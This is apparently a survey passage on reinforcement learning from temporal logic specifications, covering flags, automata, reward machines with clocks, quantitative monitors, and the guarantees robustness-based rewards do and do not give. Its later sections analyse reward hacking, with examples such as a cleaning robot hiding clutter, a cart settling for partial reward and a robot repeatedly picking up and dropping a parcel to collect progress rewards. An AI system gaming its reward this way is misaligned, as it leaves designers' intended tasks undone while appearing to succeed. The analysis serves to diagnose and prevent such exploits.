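If the simulator is differentiable, training doesn't need a separate reward for each step. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) smooths the robustness of the whole run with log-sum-exp and computes its derivative with respect to every action. The derivative shows how a small change in each action would have moved the final score, even in a run that failed, which largely removes the problem of assigning credit to individual actions. As in *STL-SVPIO*, a population of candidates spreads out as it improves, but here the candidates are policies instead of action sequences. The method was compared with reinforcement learning that used dense rewards written and refined by large language models. It had the highest average success on five of six tasks for drones and a robot arm, which included returning a ping-pong ball to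 a target. The policies for two of the tasks also worked on real hardware without further training. Because robustness is still based on a minimum, the derivatives concentrate on a few critical steps and tend to vanish over long runs.

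## Automata and reward machines that remember progress

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markovian reward, but robustness is not Markovian. Suppose a robot has to visit region A and then region B. In the corridor between them, it should head for A if it has not been there yet and for B if it has. Its position is the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only the position must be wrong in one of them. The reward also depends on history, because arriving at B should be rewarded only if the robot has already been to A. Deadlines add a dependence on time. With one step left, the robot should go straight to its goal, but with fifty left it may have something better to do first.

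### Adding recent history to the state

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, store the last $\tau$ states and treat the list as one state. They consider formulas of the form "always $\varphi$" or "eventually $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ covers a limited stretch of time and $\tau$ is the number of samples in that stretch. In one task, an agent on a grid of 16 cells had to visit both A and B within every window of two steps. Checking a window takes three samples, so the agent's state becomes a list of three cells, and 676 such lists are physically possible. In general, $m$ states can produce up to $m^\tau$ lists.

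The robustness of the whole run is a minimum or maximum over these windows, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes a sum. Aksaray and colleagues therefore reward each step with $e^{\beta\rho}$ for "eventually" and $-e^{-\beta\rho}$ for "always", where $\rho$ is the robustness of the latest window and $\beta$ is 50. Because $\beta$ is so large, the window that determines the run's robustness also dominates the sum. Their proof that this substitution loses little treats averaging the exponentials as equivalent to averaging their logarithms, which is correct only if all of a policy's runs are alike. For example, a policy that passes through its goal once in one run out of a hundred, with a margin of 0.5, earns on average about 220 times as much reward as a policy that does so in every run with a margin of 0.3.

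The method still worked on the grid. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 94% of test runs, compared with 73% for a policy whose reward recorded only whether each window satisfied $\varphi$. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness giving partial credit for near misses.

A neural network takes the history as extra inputs, so a state of 20 numbers stored for 500 steps gives 10,000 inputs, even if the task depends on a single fact, such as whether the robot has been to A. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the history with counters called flags. To visit A in every window of $h$ steps, the agent only needs to know how long ago it was last there, so the flag jumps to 1 at A and then counts down to 0. The paper compares the two methods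 on a 36-cell version of the patrol task, with 10,000 training episodes each.

| Samples per window | Training time, flags | Training time, history | Values to learn, flags | Values to learn, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 min | 21 min | 2,916 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 18 min | 290 min | 8,100 | 1 million |
| 6 | 24 min | out of memory | 11,664 | 8.1 million |

The flags work only for formulas with limited nesting and no "until". *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) converts the flags to continuous values so that a neural network can take them as inputs along with the current state.

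### A machine for "A, then B, never C"

An automaton derived from the formula can summarize history more generally. For example, $F(A\wedge FB)\wedge G\neg C$ requires the agent to visit A, then B, and never enter C. If the three regions do not overlap, four states are enough.

| Current state | At A | At B | At C | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A reached | Start | Failed | Start |
| A reached | A reached | Done | Failed | A reached |
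| Done | Done | Done | Failed | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Suppose the robot visits B, then A, then B again. The automaton stays in "start" on the first visit to B, moves to "A reached" on the visit to A, and moves to "done" on the second visit to B. If the agent's state is the pair (position, automaton state), the two visits to B correspond to different states and can earn different rewards.

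This pairing is the *product construction*. Let $L(s')$ be the set of propositions true in state $s'$, and $\delta$ the automaton's transition rule. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

$$T\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot moves as before, and the automaton changes state in response. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that nobody needs to build the full set of pairs. The training program keeps the current automaton state in memory and updates it after every step.

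The designer must still decide which transitions to reward. Giving one point for the move from "A reached" to "done" makes the robot finish the sequence, but the robot loses nothing if it touches C afterwards. Giving a point for every step in "done" fixes this, because a robot that touches C loses all its later points.

A *reward machine* is an automaton whose transitions carry rewards. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, argue that since people have to program the reward anyway, the agent may as well have access to the code. A learner that knows the machine can split the task at the machine's states or add intermediate rewards for moving closer to the end. It can also reason counterfactually. When the robot reaches B without having been to A, it earns nothing, but the machine also specifies what the same move would have earned in the state "A reached", so the learner can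 update its estimates for both cases from one experience.

### Formulas about runs that never end

A task like "keep returning to the dock" never finishes, so it needs a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run only if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The agent usually earns one point of reward for each visit to an accepting state.

Some formulas require a Büchi automaton to guess. For example, $FG\,a$ means that from some point on, $a$ always holds. However long $a$ has held, it may still fail later, so no observation identifies that point. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton guesses it, and in general its guesses may depend on future events that the agent cannot foresee. Deterministic Rabin automata need no guesses, but their acceptance condition is more complicated because a run must visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient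 Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that both types cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first method for learning such objectives without a model of the environment, using *limit-deterministic* Büchi automata. These have an initial part where guesses are allowed and a final part where each input leads to exactly one next state. The final part contains all the accepting states, and no transition leaves it. Jackermeier and Abate give the example $(FG\,a)\vee F\,b$. The automaton moves to an accepting state as soon as it reads $b$. It can also jump to another accepting state without reading anything, after which a single step without $a$ makes the run fail. In the product, the jump is an extra action for the agent, which should wait to take it until it can keep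 $a$ true from then on.

Discounting later rewards can make a policy that reaches accepting states quickly but unreliably score higher than a slower, more reliable one. *Eventual discounting* applies the discount $\gamma$ only when the run visits an accepting state, so the steps between visits don't reduce the reward. Jackermeier and Abate show that the policy with the most reward then has a satisfaction probability within $2\ln(1/\gamma)\,O$ of the best possible, where $O$ is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $O=5$, that is about 0.10. They still prefer ordinary discounting in practice, because eventual discounting gives a policy that reaches its goal in a thousand steps the same reward as one that takes ten. With other automaton rewards, the policy with the most reward can be the wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning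 with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) avoids this by using a reward machine whose rewards the agent maximizes as a long-run average.

### Rewarding progress along a cycle

These rewards are sparse. In a test world called FlatWorld, an agent has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. It gets no reward until it happens to visit all three, which an untrained agent may never do. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, reduced the problem by using an automaton with several accepting sets and recording which ones the run had visited. The agent earns a reward each time it visits a set it has not visited recently, instead of one reward for the whole round.

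Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, reward every useful transition of the automaton. Their method, CyclER, first lists all detour-free paths from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state, and all detour-free cycles from one accepting state to the next. A transition on a path of length $n$ earns a reward of $1/n$, but only once before the agent next visits an accepting state. After the run, CyclER computes the rewards for each stretch between accepting visits under every path or cycle, and keeps the rewards from the path or cycle with the highest total.

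In the FlatWorld example, the agent visits red, wanders and then visits green. The automaton offers three paths:

- All three regions at once. The agent has made no progress on this path and would earn 0.
- Red, then green and yellow together. The visit to red earns 1/2.
- Red, then green, then yellow. The visits to red and green earn 1/3 each.

The last path has the highest total, 2/3, so the agent receives 1/3 for each of its two visits, even though it has not completed a round. The designer does not have to remove physically impossible paths, such as those that require being in green and yellow at the same time, because agents never get far along them. A quantitative version also rewards movement towards the next transition, using the change in that transition's robustness from one step to the next.

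Shah and colleagues tested CyclER on agents that also earned an unrelated reward, such as one for entering bonus regions. They used the quantitative version in two simulated robot tasks, one with four zones to patrol and one with two buttons to keep pressing. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per test run.

| Reward for the formula | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
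| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Accepting visits only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Accepting visits only, no unrelated reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Robustness of the whole run (TLTL) | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robustness of short windows | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The agents with unshaped rewards mostly ignored the formula and collected bonuses unrelated to it. In FlatWorld, they earned 103 bonus points on average, compared with 45 for CyclER. The robustness rewards probably failed because the robustness of $GF\varphi$ depends only on the last sample, so a robot that should keep visiting four zones gets its best score by ending up somewhere between them. CyclER is sensitive to the weight of the formula's reward relative to the bonuses. In FlatWorld, the agent made no accepting visits with a weight of 100 or 200 and about two with a weight of 300.

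### Reward machines with clocks

None of these automata can measure time, so they cannot handle the delivery robot's slowing-down rule, which may need several clocks running at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) solves this with *one-clock alternating timed automata*. An alternating automaton branches in two ways. At an "or", it follows one branch, which the agent selects with an extra action, like the jump described above. At an "and", it splits into copies that each need only one clock, and all of them must accept. For the slowing-down rule, one copy keeps watching for people while the other sets its clock to zero and waits for the robot to slow down.

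The reward machine stores the copies in a memory list. Each entry has a clock value and a set of shares that describe how a total of 1 is divided among the automaton's locations (its states, apart from the clock). When a copy splits, its share splits equally, and resetting the clock creates a new entry. The reward at each step is a constant $r$ times the total share in accepting locations. The agent observes the list along with its own state, which makes the reward Markovian.

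Bozkurt and colleagues also treat a predicate with a small margin as partly true and partly false, as if the measurement were noisy, so shares can flow along both transitions at once.

In their worked example, a position $x$ must, from some point on, return to the band from 3 to 5 within one time unit whenever it leaves. The automaton has five locations. The agent leaves the waiting location at step 1 by committing to the rule. Of the other four, "committed" and "returned" are accepting, while "timer running" and "late" are not. The softened predicate sets the degree to which $x$ is inside the band to 0.5 plus its distance inside the nearer edge, limited to between 0 and 1. The example uses $r=0.1$.

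| Step | $x$ | Time since last step | Committed | Timer running | Returned | Late | Timer clocks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9, 0.0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2, 0.3 | 0.09 |

At step 2, $x$ is 0.1 inside the band and counts as 0.6 inside and 0.4 outside. Of the outside part, 0.2 stays committed and 0.2 starts a timer. At step 3, $x$ is on the edge, so half of the committed share counts as outside, and half of that starts another timer. Half of the earlier timer's share counts as having returned. At step 4, $x$ is well inside the band. The newer timer has reached only 0.3, so its whole share returns in time, but the older one has reached 1.2, so the 0.1 still waiting there is permanently late.

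Under the exact predicate, $x$ stayed within the band after step 1. The robot has still permanently lost a tenth of its reward because it stayed close to the edge, which is how this method rewards margins.

The equal split gives earlier deadlines more weight in the reward, although the formula treats them all equally. Bozkurt and colleagues do not discuss this side effect. With exact predicates, the timer for the first departure gets half of the total share, the next gets a quarter, and the tenth gets less than a thousandth, so missing the tenth deadline hardly changes the reward. This may do little harm if the agent learns a general habit of returning promptly.

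### What a return of 1 guarantees

An agent with its whole share in accepting locations earns $r$ at every step. With a discount of $1-r$, these rewards add up to

$$r+r(1-r)+r(1-r)^2+\dots=1.$$

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The return of a single run cannot exceed 1, so the average can be 1 only if essentially every run earns the full reward at every step. In those runs, no share is ever in a non-accepting location, and every copy of the automaton accepts.

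The converse is false, because a policy can satisfy the formula and still have a return below 1. In the worked example, a robot that leaves the band and always returns in time satisfies the formula, but while it is outside, some of its share is in "timer running" and earns nothing. Returns are also below 1 for any task that takes time to complete, because the steps before completion do not earn the full reward. This includes all the tasks in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, so the guarantee does not cover any of the policies they trained. For returns below 1, the theory they adapt gives at best a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, because nobody knows whether every STL formula has a limit-deterministic alternating automaton.

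### The effect of adding a deadline

The experiments used five simulated environments: a cart with a pole, two robot arms called Reacher and Pusher, the Fetch manipulator and the Adroit robot hand. In each, the specification concerned one horizontal position, $x$, rescaled to start near zero. The partial task required $x$ to go above 3, then below −3, and to stay between −6 and 6 throughout. The full task also required $x$ to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps after every visit to either target region. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and Bozkurt and colleagues switched off the environments' own rewards.

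Two common ways of giving a policy memory served as baselines for the reward machine. One adds the last 5, 50 or 500 values of $x$ to the observation, and the other uses a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. Both baselines received the robustness computed by RTAMT as their reward at every step. Each method trained for 400,000 steps on each of five random seeds.

On the partial task, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the other methods everywhere except on Fetch, where they were competitive. With the deadline, the reward machine still satisfied the specification in all or nearly all test runs, while the other methods did much worse than on the partial task. Replacing the softened predicates with exact ones hardly changed the satisfaction rate but usually lowered the robustness.

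It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from memory, because the reward machine changes both what the agent observes and the rewards it receives, and no experiment changed only one of them. A recurrent network trained on the reward machine's rewards would have been an informative comparison, since robustness is a poor reward for this task even with perfect memory. One missed deadline keeps the robustness of an "always" formula at its minimum for the rest of the run. The results are also available only as learning curves, smoothed with a filter that keeps the highest recent value, which makes every method look steadier than it was.

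The list held at most 50 entries. Once it was full, the machine discarded the share of any new entry, as if that deadline had already been missed. Bozkurt and colleagues call this fixed capacity the method's fundamental limitation, because a specification can start many timers at once. They suggest storing ranges of clock values instead of single values. For the five-location automaton in the example, each entry holds one clock value and five shares, so 50 entries take 300 numbers, still far fewer than the 10,000 inputs of a full history.

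### Registers instead of locations

If the specification has no deadlines, a monitor can store a few running minima and maxima instead of most of the history. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) builds such monitors for a version of LTL in which every proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The monitor keeps the minima and maxima in registers and outputs the formula's value as the reward at each step. Its size grows linearly with the size of the formula.

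For "A, then B", two registers are enough. If $a$ and $b$ are the degrees to which the robot is currently at A and at B, the updates are

$$m\leftarrow\max(m,a),\qquad n\leftarrow\max\big(n,\min(m,b)\big),$$

and $n$ is the reward. A robot that was at A to degree 0.9 and is now at B to degree 0.7 earns 0.7. The updates that Adalat and Belardinelli print for a similar formula combine the current $a$ with the highest $b$ so far, which would credit B before A. This may be a slip in the presentation rather than in their code.

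A more basic gap in their product construction is that it pairs the robot's state with the monitor's finite state but omits the registers, which the reward depends on. Under "eventually $a$", a robot at a place where $a=0.3$ receives a reward of 0.9 if it has already visited a place where $a=0.9$, and 0.3 otherwise. The paired state does not distinguish these cases. Adding the registers to the robot's observation would make the reward Markovian.

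After an agent violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all rewards with a fixed penalty or zero for the rest of the run. This stops the agent from making up for the violation with later success, but it also removes any reason to avoid further violations.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with true-or-false monitors and with the standard hand-written rewards in 12 environments. They measured average task completion during training.

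| Environment | Hand-written | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, by a wide margin where the task had a natural measure of progress and by very little on most of the small grids. The exception was Frozen Lake, so the claim that the quantitative monitor always does at least as well as the true-or-false one is slightly too strong. The quantitative monitor clearly beat the hand-written reward in only two environments.

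### Hand-written machines with STL events

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), the designer draws a small reward machine by hand instead of compiling it from a formula, and labels its transitions with short STL formulas, such as "too close to the car in front for ten steps". An online monitor computes each formula's robustness interval, and the machine takes the transition when the relevant end of the interval crosses a threshold. Several machines can run in parallel, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. This keeps the machines small and readable, but a high reward does not guarantee that the agent satisfies an overall specification.

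It also brings back some history dependence, since the machine's state does not include how long the car has been too close. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest adding the formulas' robustness to the observation. That helps, but you generally can't tell from a single number how many of the ten steps have passed.

They tested a three-state machine on a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, all five agents trained with the machine learned the task and needed 27 steps on average. The averages for ordinary training imply that only one agent in five learned it. The machine also gave a reward for picking up the key, which the ordinary reward did not, so the comparison again does not separate the effect of memory from the effect of denser rewards.

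In their cart-pole task, the cart had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right, with the pole upright throughout. The machine paid one point per step at first, two after the visit to A and ten in B. Some of the ten training runs produced a cart that went to A and stayed on the left, earning two points a step. Their total reward was about 800, compared with 3,000 for carts that completed the task. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart was "stuck":

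$$F_{[100,200]}\,G_{[0,300]}\,(x<0).$$

With this rule, all ten training runs succeeded, even though the penalty is mild. The rule applies only after the cart has spent 300 consecutive steps on the left, counted from step 100 or later, so it can affect at most the last 100 steps of a 500-step episode. But the designers could write the rule only because they had already seen how the agent was exploiting the reward.

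## When the reward rises but the formula is not satisfied

Reward hacking occurs when a policy collects more reward without getting better at the task the designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, many of which fit this description. It illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot that learns to minimize visible clutter and so hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. When the reward comes from a formula, the reward may rise while the formula stays violated, or the policy may satisfy the formula without doing what the designer intended.

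Robustness seems to rule out a rising reward with a violated formula. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe reward hacking as a rise in expected return that does not reflect better satisfaction of the specification. They propose robustness as the reward because a positive value guarantees satisfaction. Spelled out, the argument runs:

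1. A trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the formula.
2. Training produces a policy with positive robustness.
3. So the trained policy satisfies the formula.

Step 1 is the soundness theorem, and the argument works for a single trajectory. But a policy produces many trajectories, because starting positions vary, people move, wheels slip and the policy itself may act at random. Li and colleagues maximize expected robustness, the average over these trajectories. This average can be positive even if many individual trajectories have negative robustness.

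### Large margins can pay for failures

Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from people. Policy A takes a narrow corridor and passes everyone at 0.6 metres, so its margin is 0.1 in every run. Policy B takes an open hall. In 70% of runs it stays 1.5 metres from everyone, a margin of 1.0, and in the other 30% it bumps into someone, a margin of −0.5. Its expected robustness is

$$0.7\times1.0-0.3\times0.5=0.55,$$

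compared with 0.1 for A. Training on expected robustness therefore favours B, although A always satisfies the formula and B fails in three runs out of ten.

An obvious repair is to stop paying for clearance that nobody needs. If every margin above 0.1 counts as 0.1, A still scores 0.1 and B drops to −0.08. But the depth of a violation still affects the average, and that causes trouble elsewhere. Consider a robot that has to stop within 0.2 metres of its dock. Policy C manages this in 90% of runs and ends up two metres too far away in the rest. Policy D misses by one centimetre in half of its runs. With the cap, and with successful runs that all reach it, the scores are

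$$C:\ 0.9\times0.1-0.1\times2=-0.11,\qquad D:\ 0.5\times0.1-0.5\times0.01=0.045.$$

The capped reward prefers D, which fails five times as often as C.

No choice of cap avoids this entirely. If two satisfying runs can have different scores, a policy that usually gets the higher score and very occasionally fails can have a better average than a policy that always gets the lower one. If two violating runs can have different scores, a policy that fails slightly more often can have a better average because its failures are less severe. Only a reward with one value for satisfaction and one for violation always ranks policies by satisfaction probability, and that reward gives no guidance to a learner that has not yet succeeded.

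Giving D the higher reward seems correct if the depth of a violation tracks the harm it does. The 0.2-metre threshold was arbitrary, so a centimetre hardly matters, while a robot two metres from its dock isn't charging. When depth does track harm, a capped average may well be a better objective than satisfaction probability, but it is a different objective, and the designer should choose it deliberately. Margins often don't measure harm, however. Passing ten centimetres too close to a person gives the same number as passing ten centimetres too close to a wall. The argument also doesn't justify using uncapped robustness, where B's unneeded clearance in good runs offsets its collisions in bad ones.

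### What a high average guarantees

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that a high average score does imply a minimum satisfaction probability. Let $U$ be a run's final robustness plus any safety penalties it has collected, which are never positive. In their method, TBTCL, $U$ also includes scale and discount factors, and it differs from the total reward only by a constant that depends on the starting state. Let $U^*>0$ be the highest value of $U$ that any feasible run can reach. A violating run has $U\le0$ and a satisfying run has $U\le U^*$, so splitting the average into these two groups gives

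$$E[U]=E[U;\text{satisfied}]+E[U;\text{violated}]\;\le\;U^*\,P(\text{satisfied})+0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\text{satisfied})\ge\frac{E[U]}{U^*}.$$

If no feasible run does better than B's good ones, $U^*$ is 1.0. The bound then guarantees that B satisfies the formula in at least 55% of runs and A in at least 10%. The true rates are 70% for B and 100% for A, so both bounds are correct, but choosing the policy with the higher bound would mean choosing B, which satisfies the formula less often.

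The reason is visible in the gap between the two sides:

$$U^*P(\text{satisfied})-E[U]=E[U^*-U;\text{satisfied}]+E[-U;\text{violated}].$$

The bound is looser the further satisfying runs fall short of the best possible margin and the further violating runs fall below zero. The slack is 0.9 for A, because all its runs have a small margin, and 0.15 for B, because of its collisions. Capping the score can reduce this slack, and the proof still holds because it works for any score that obeys the same two limits. With a cap of 0.1, $U^*$ is also 0.1, and the bound for A rises to 100%, but the bound for B becomes negative and therefore uninformative.

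The bound is also of little use for testing a finished policy. Estimating the average score requires running the policy many times, and the same runs can be used to count how often it satisfies the formula. The bound's value is theoretical, because it connects the average score that training maximizes to the probability of satisfying the formula, which is what matters.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner show that a policy with the highest expected return satisfies the specification with probability 1 if transitions are deterministic, there are finitely many actions and every starting state allows some run with $U>0$. From each starting state, such a policy can follow the best trajectory every time, so high returns on some runs can't offset failures on others. This is the original three-step argument with the missing assumption added. It applies to the best possible policy, which training may not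 find. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that in random environments, a policy that usually satisfies the specification by a large margin but occasionally violates it can have a higher expected return than one that always satisfies it by a small margin.

Bozkurt and colleagues maximize satisfaction probability instead because of the same problem. They worry about policies that achieve high robustness in a few runs and violate the specification in most. For example, a policy with a margin of 6 in one run out of ten and −0.5 in the other nine averages 0.15, which beats policy A. They therefore report robustness only as an additional measure.

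Softening the predicates brings back part of the problem. With the softening from the worked example, a rule that depends on one critical moment counts as 60% satisfied in every run of A, where the margin is 0.1 m. B fully satisfies the rule in 70% of runs and fails it completely in the rest, so it averages 70% and again scores higher than A. If the sensors really are that noisy, this ranking is right, because a 0.1 m margin would often turn out to be a violation. If they are less noisy, the designer should narrow the softened band. With exact predicates, A scores 100% and B scores 70%.

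### Near misses that add up

Smooth approximations of robustness allow reward hacking even without averaging over runs. As the earlier five-step example showed, log-sum-exp can give a positive score to a robot that waits just outside its goal region and never enters it. It can even rank that robot above one that succeeds. With sharpness $k=10$, the waiting robot scores 0.111 for the "eventually" part of the formula, while the original robot, which reaches the goal at step 4 with 0.1 metres to spare, scores 0.105. Singh and Saha defend unsound rewards on the grounds that only the ranking of behaviours matters in training, but that defence fails here because the ranking is wrong.

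Li and colleagues use this approximation in their 2017 method and state that smoothing leaves the best trajectory unchanged. That cannot be true at every fixed $k$. If the two trajectories above are the only options, the one that fails has the higher smoothed score at $k=10$. Raising $k$ to 50 corrects the ranking, with the waiting robot scoring −0.018. The other fix is to use one of the sound approximations described earlier.

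### Early success at a discount

Discounting can make an agent prefer a policy that satisfies the formula less often, even when the automaton gives reward only for satisfying it. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching its dock, with a discount of 0.99 per step. A short cut takes 10 steps and reaches the dock 80% of the time, and the long way takes 100 steps and always reaches it. The short cut is worth $0.8\times0.99^{10}\approx0.72$ and the long way $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, so the robot learns to take the short cut and fails in a fifth of its runs. With a discount of 0.999, the values are 0.79 and 0.90, and the robot takes the long way. But if the long way takes 1,000 steps, it is worth only 0.37 even at 0.999, and the robot takes the short cut again.

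Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem if the designer must fix it without knowing the environment's probabilities. In their proof, an agent chooses once between a gamble, which leads immediately to either the goal or a dead end, and a waiting room. If the gamble always works and the agent can never leave the waiting room, a correct reward must favour the gamble by some fixed amount. Now suppose that the gamble very occasionally fails, and that an agent in the waiting room has a tiny chance of moving to the goal at each step. Waiting now reaches the goal with certainty, but usually so late that its discounted reward barely changes. The reward therefore still favours the gamble, even though waiting is now the better choice.

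The proof does not depend on how the reward is computed, so giving the reward machine more memory does not help. The gamble in the proof may fail only very rarely, so the theorem alone does not show that the loss is large. The short-cut example shows that the loss can be large for a given discount.

Alur and colleagues show that using long-run average reward fully solves this problem for "reach the goal" and "never enter this area". If the robot earns one point at every step after reaching its dock, the time it took to get there doesn't affect its average over an infinite run. The expected average reward is then 0.8 for the short cut and 1 for the long way, equal to their probabilities of satisfying the formula.

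The same repair fails for tasks that recur forever. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that makes an accepting transition at every step in half of its runs and never in the other half. The formula requires only infinitely many accepting transitions, at any frequency, so the first policy always satisfies it and the second does so in half of its runs. Yet their long-run averages are 0.1 and 0.5. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine built from the formula alone can handle "infinitely often $b$" with average rewards in every environment. They left open whether one could build a machine for the particular environment's states and actions, which is what the optimality-preserving translation of 2024, mentioned earlier, does. Eventual discounting also removes the preference for speed, but its guarantee is approximate.

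### A reward that commits too early

A Rabin automaton accepts a run if it meets at least one of several conditions. Each condition is a pair $(B,G)$, which a run meets by making transitions in $G$ infinitely often and transitions in $B$ only finitely often. As Hahn and colleagues recount, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014 turning each pair into its own reward, positive for $G$ and negative for $B$. They claimed that if some policy is certain to satisfy the formula, maximizing one of these rewards, with a suitable discount and a large enough penalty, will produce such a policy.

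Hahn and colleagues refute this claim with a square of four cells. The robot starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells have the labels $g_0$ and $g_1$, and the opposite corner has the label $b$. The robot can rest, which keeps it where it is, or go, which moves it along its row with probability $p$ and along its column otherwise. The formula is

$$(FG\,g_0\;\vee\;FG\,g_1)\;\wedge\;G\neg b,$$

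so the robot has to settle in $g_0$ or in $g_1$ and never enter $b$. This is easy. It should go once and then rest wherever it lands, which satisfies the formula with certainty.

The automaton has one pair for settling in $g_0$ and another for settling in $g_1$, and a learner with the $g_0$ reward gains nothing by settling in $g_1$. If it lands there, it does better to move again, which takes it back to the start or into $b$. With $p=\tfrac12$, its probability $V$ of ending up in $g_0$ satisfies

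$$V=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,V,$$

which gives $V=\tfrac23$. The $g_1$ reward produces the same result by symmetry. For other values of $p$, the two probabilities are $1/(2-p)$ and $1/(1+p)$, and neither reaches 1. Changing the sizes of the rewards and penalties does not help, because the mistake is to choose the pair before seeing where the robot lands.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton fixes this because its jump is an action the agent can take after its first move, when it knows which cell it is in. Hahn and colleagues' learning algorithm, run on this grid with such an automaton, found a satisfaction probability of 1, which a model checker confirmed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still prefers limit-deterministic automata because the Rabin condition is hard to turn into a reward.

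### Partial credit for unfinished work

Rewards for progress help a learner that would otherwise never find the goal, but an agent may be able to collect them without finishing. Shah and colleagues show how this can happen in an automaton with two overlapping loops. To make this concrete, imagine a warehouse robot that must keep delivering parcels. Its useful loop has three transitions, each worth a third of a point: a new order arrives, the robot picks up the parcel, and the robot delivers it. After picking up a parcel, the robot can instead drop it and go back to the shelf, which takes two more steps and earns nothing.

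With eventual discounting, rewards shrink only after a delivery. With a discount factor of 0.99 per delivery, a robot that delivers forever earns at most 100 points. A robot that keeps picking up and dropping the same parcel never triggers the discount, so it earns a third of a point every three steps without limit. It passes 100 points after about 900 steps without delivering anything. To prevent this, CyclER rewards each transition only once between visits to accepting states, so the robot earns a third of a point for its first pick-up and nothing for the later ones. The agent has to observe which transitions it has already used, because otherwise its reward would depend on history it cannot observe.

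Even an agent rewarded only for accepting transitions can get partial credit for a run that makes some of them and then gets stuck. In the method of Hahn and colleagues, each accepting transition ends the run with probability $1-\zeta$, and the agent receives one point if the run ends this way. An agent that makes $n$ accepting transitions before reaching a dead end therefore receives the point with probability $1-\zeta^n$. For $n=20$, this probability is 88% at $\zeta=0.9$, 18% at $\zeta=0.99$ and 0.2% at $\zeta=0.9999$.

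They tested this with a choice between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but leads to a dead end, and the other has none until it reaches a loop that satisfies the objective. With low values of $\zeta$ and 20,000 training episodes, Q-learning estimated the same value for both chains, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. As $\zeta$ rose, this probability jumped to 1. In theory the correct chain is better at every value of $\zeta$, but a learner with a finite number of episodes cannot detect a tiny difference.

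However, a high $\zeta$ delays the reward. At $\zeta = 0.9999$, a run passes through 10,000 accepting transitions on average before the point arrives. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that this translation needs long episodes, and they replace it with an equivalent discounted reward. To see why this is possible, suppose the agent instead receives the expected value of each chance at the point. It gets $1-\zeta$ at every accepting transition, and all later rewards are multiplied by $\zeta$. After $n$ accepting transitions the total is again $1-\zeta^n$, but the agent receives it gradually instead of waiting for a single point.

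### Exploits observed in training

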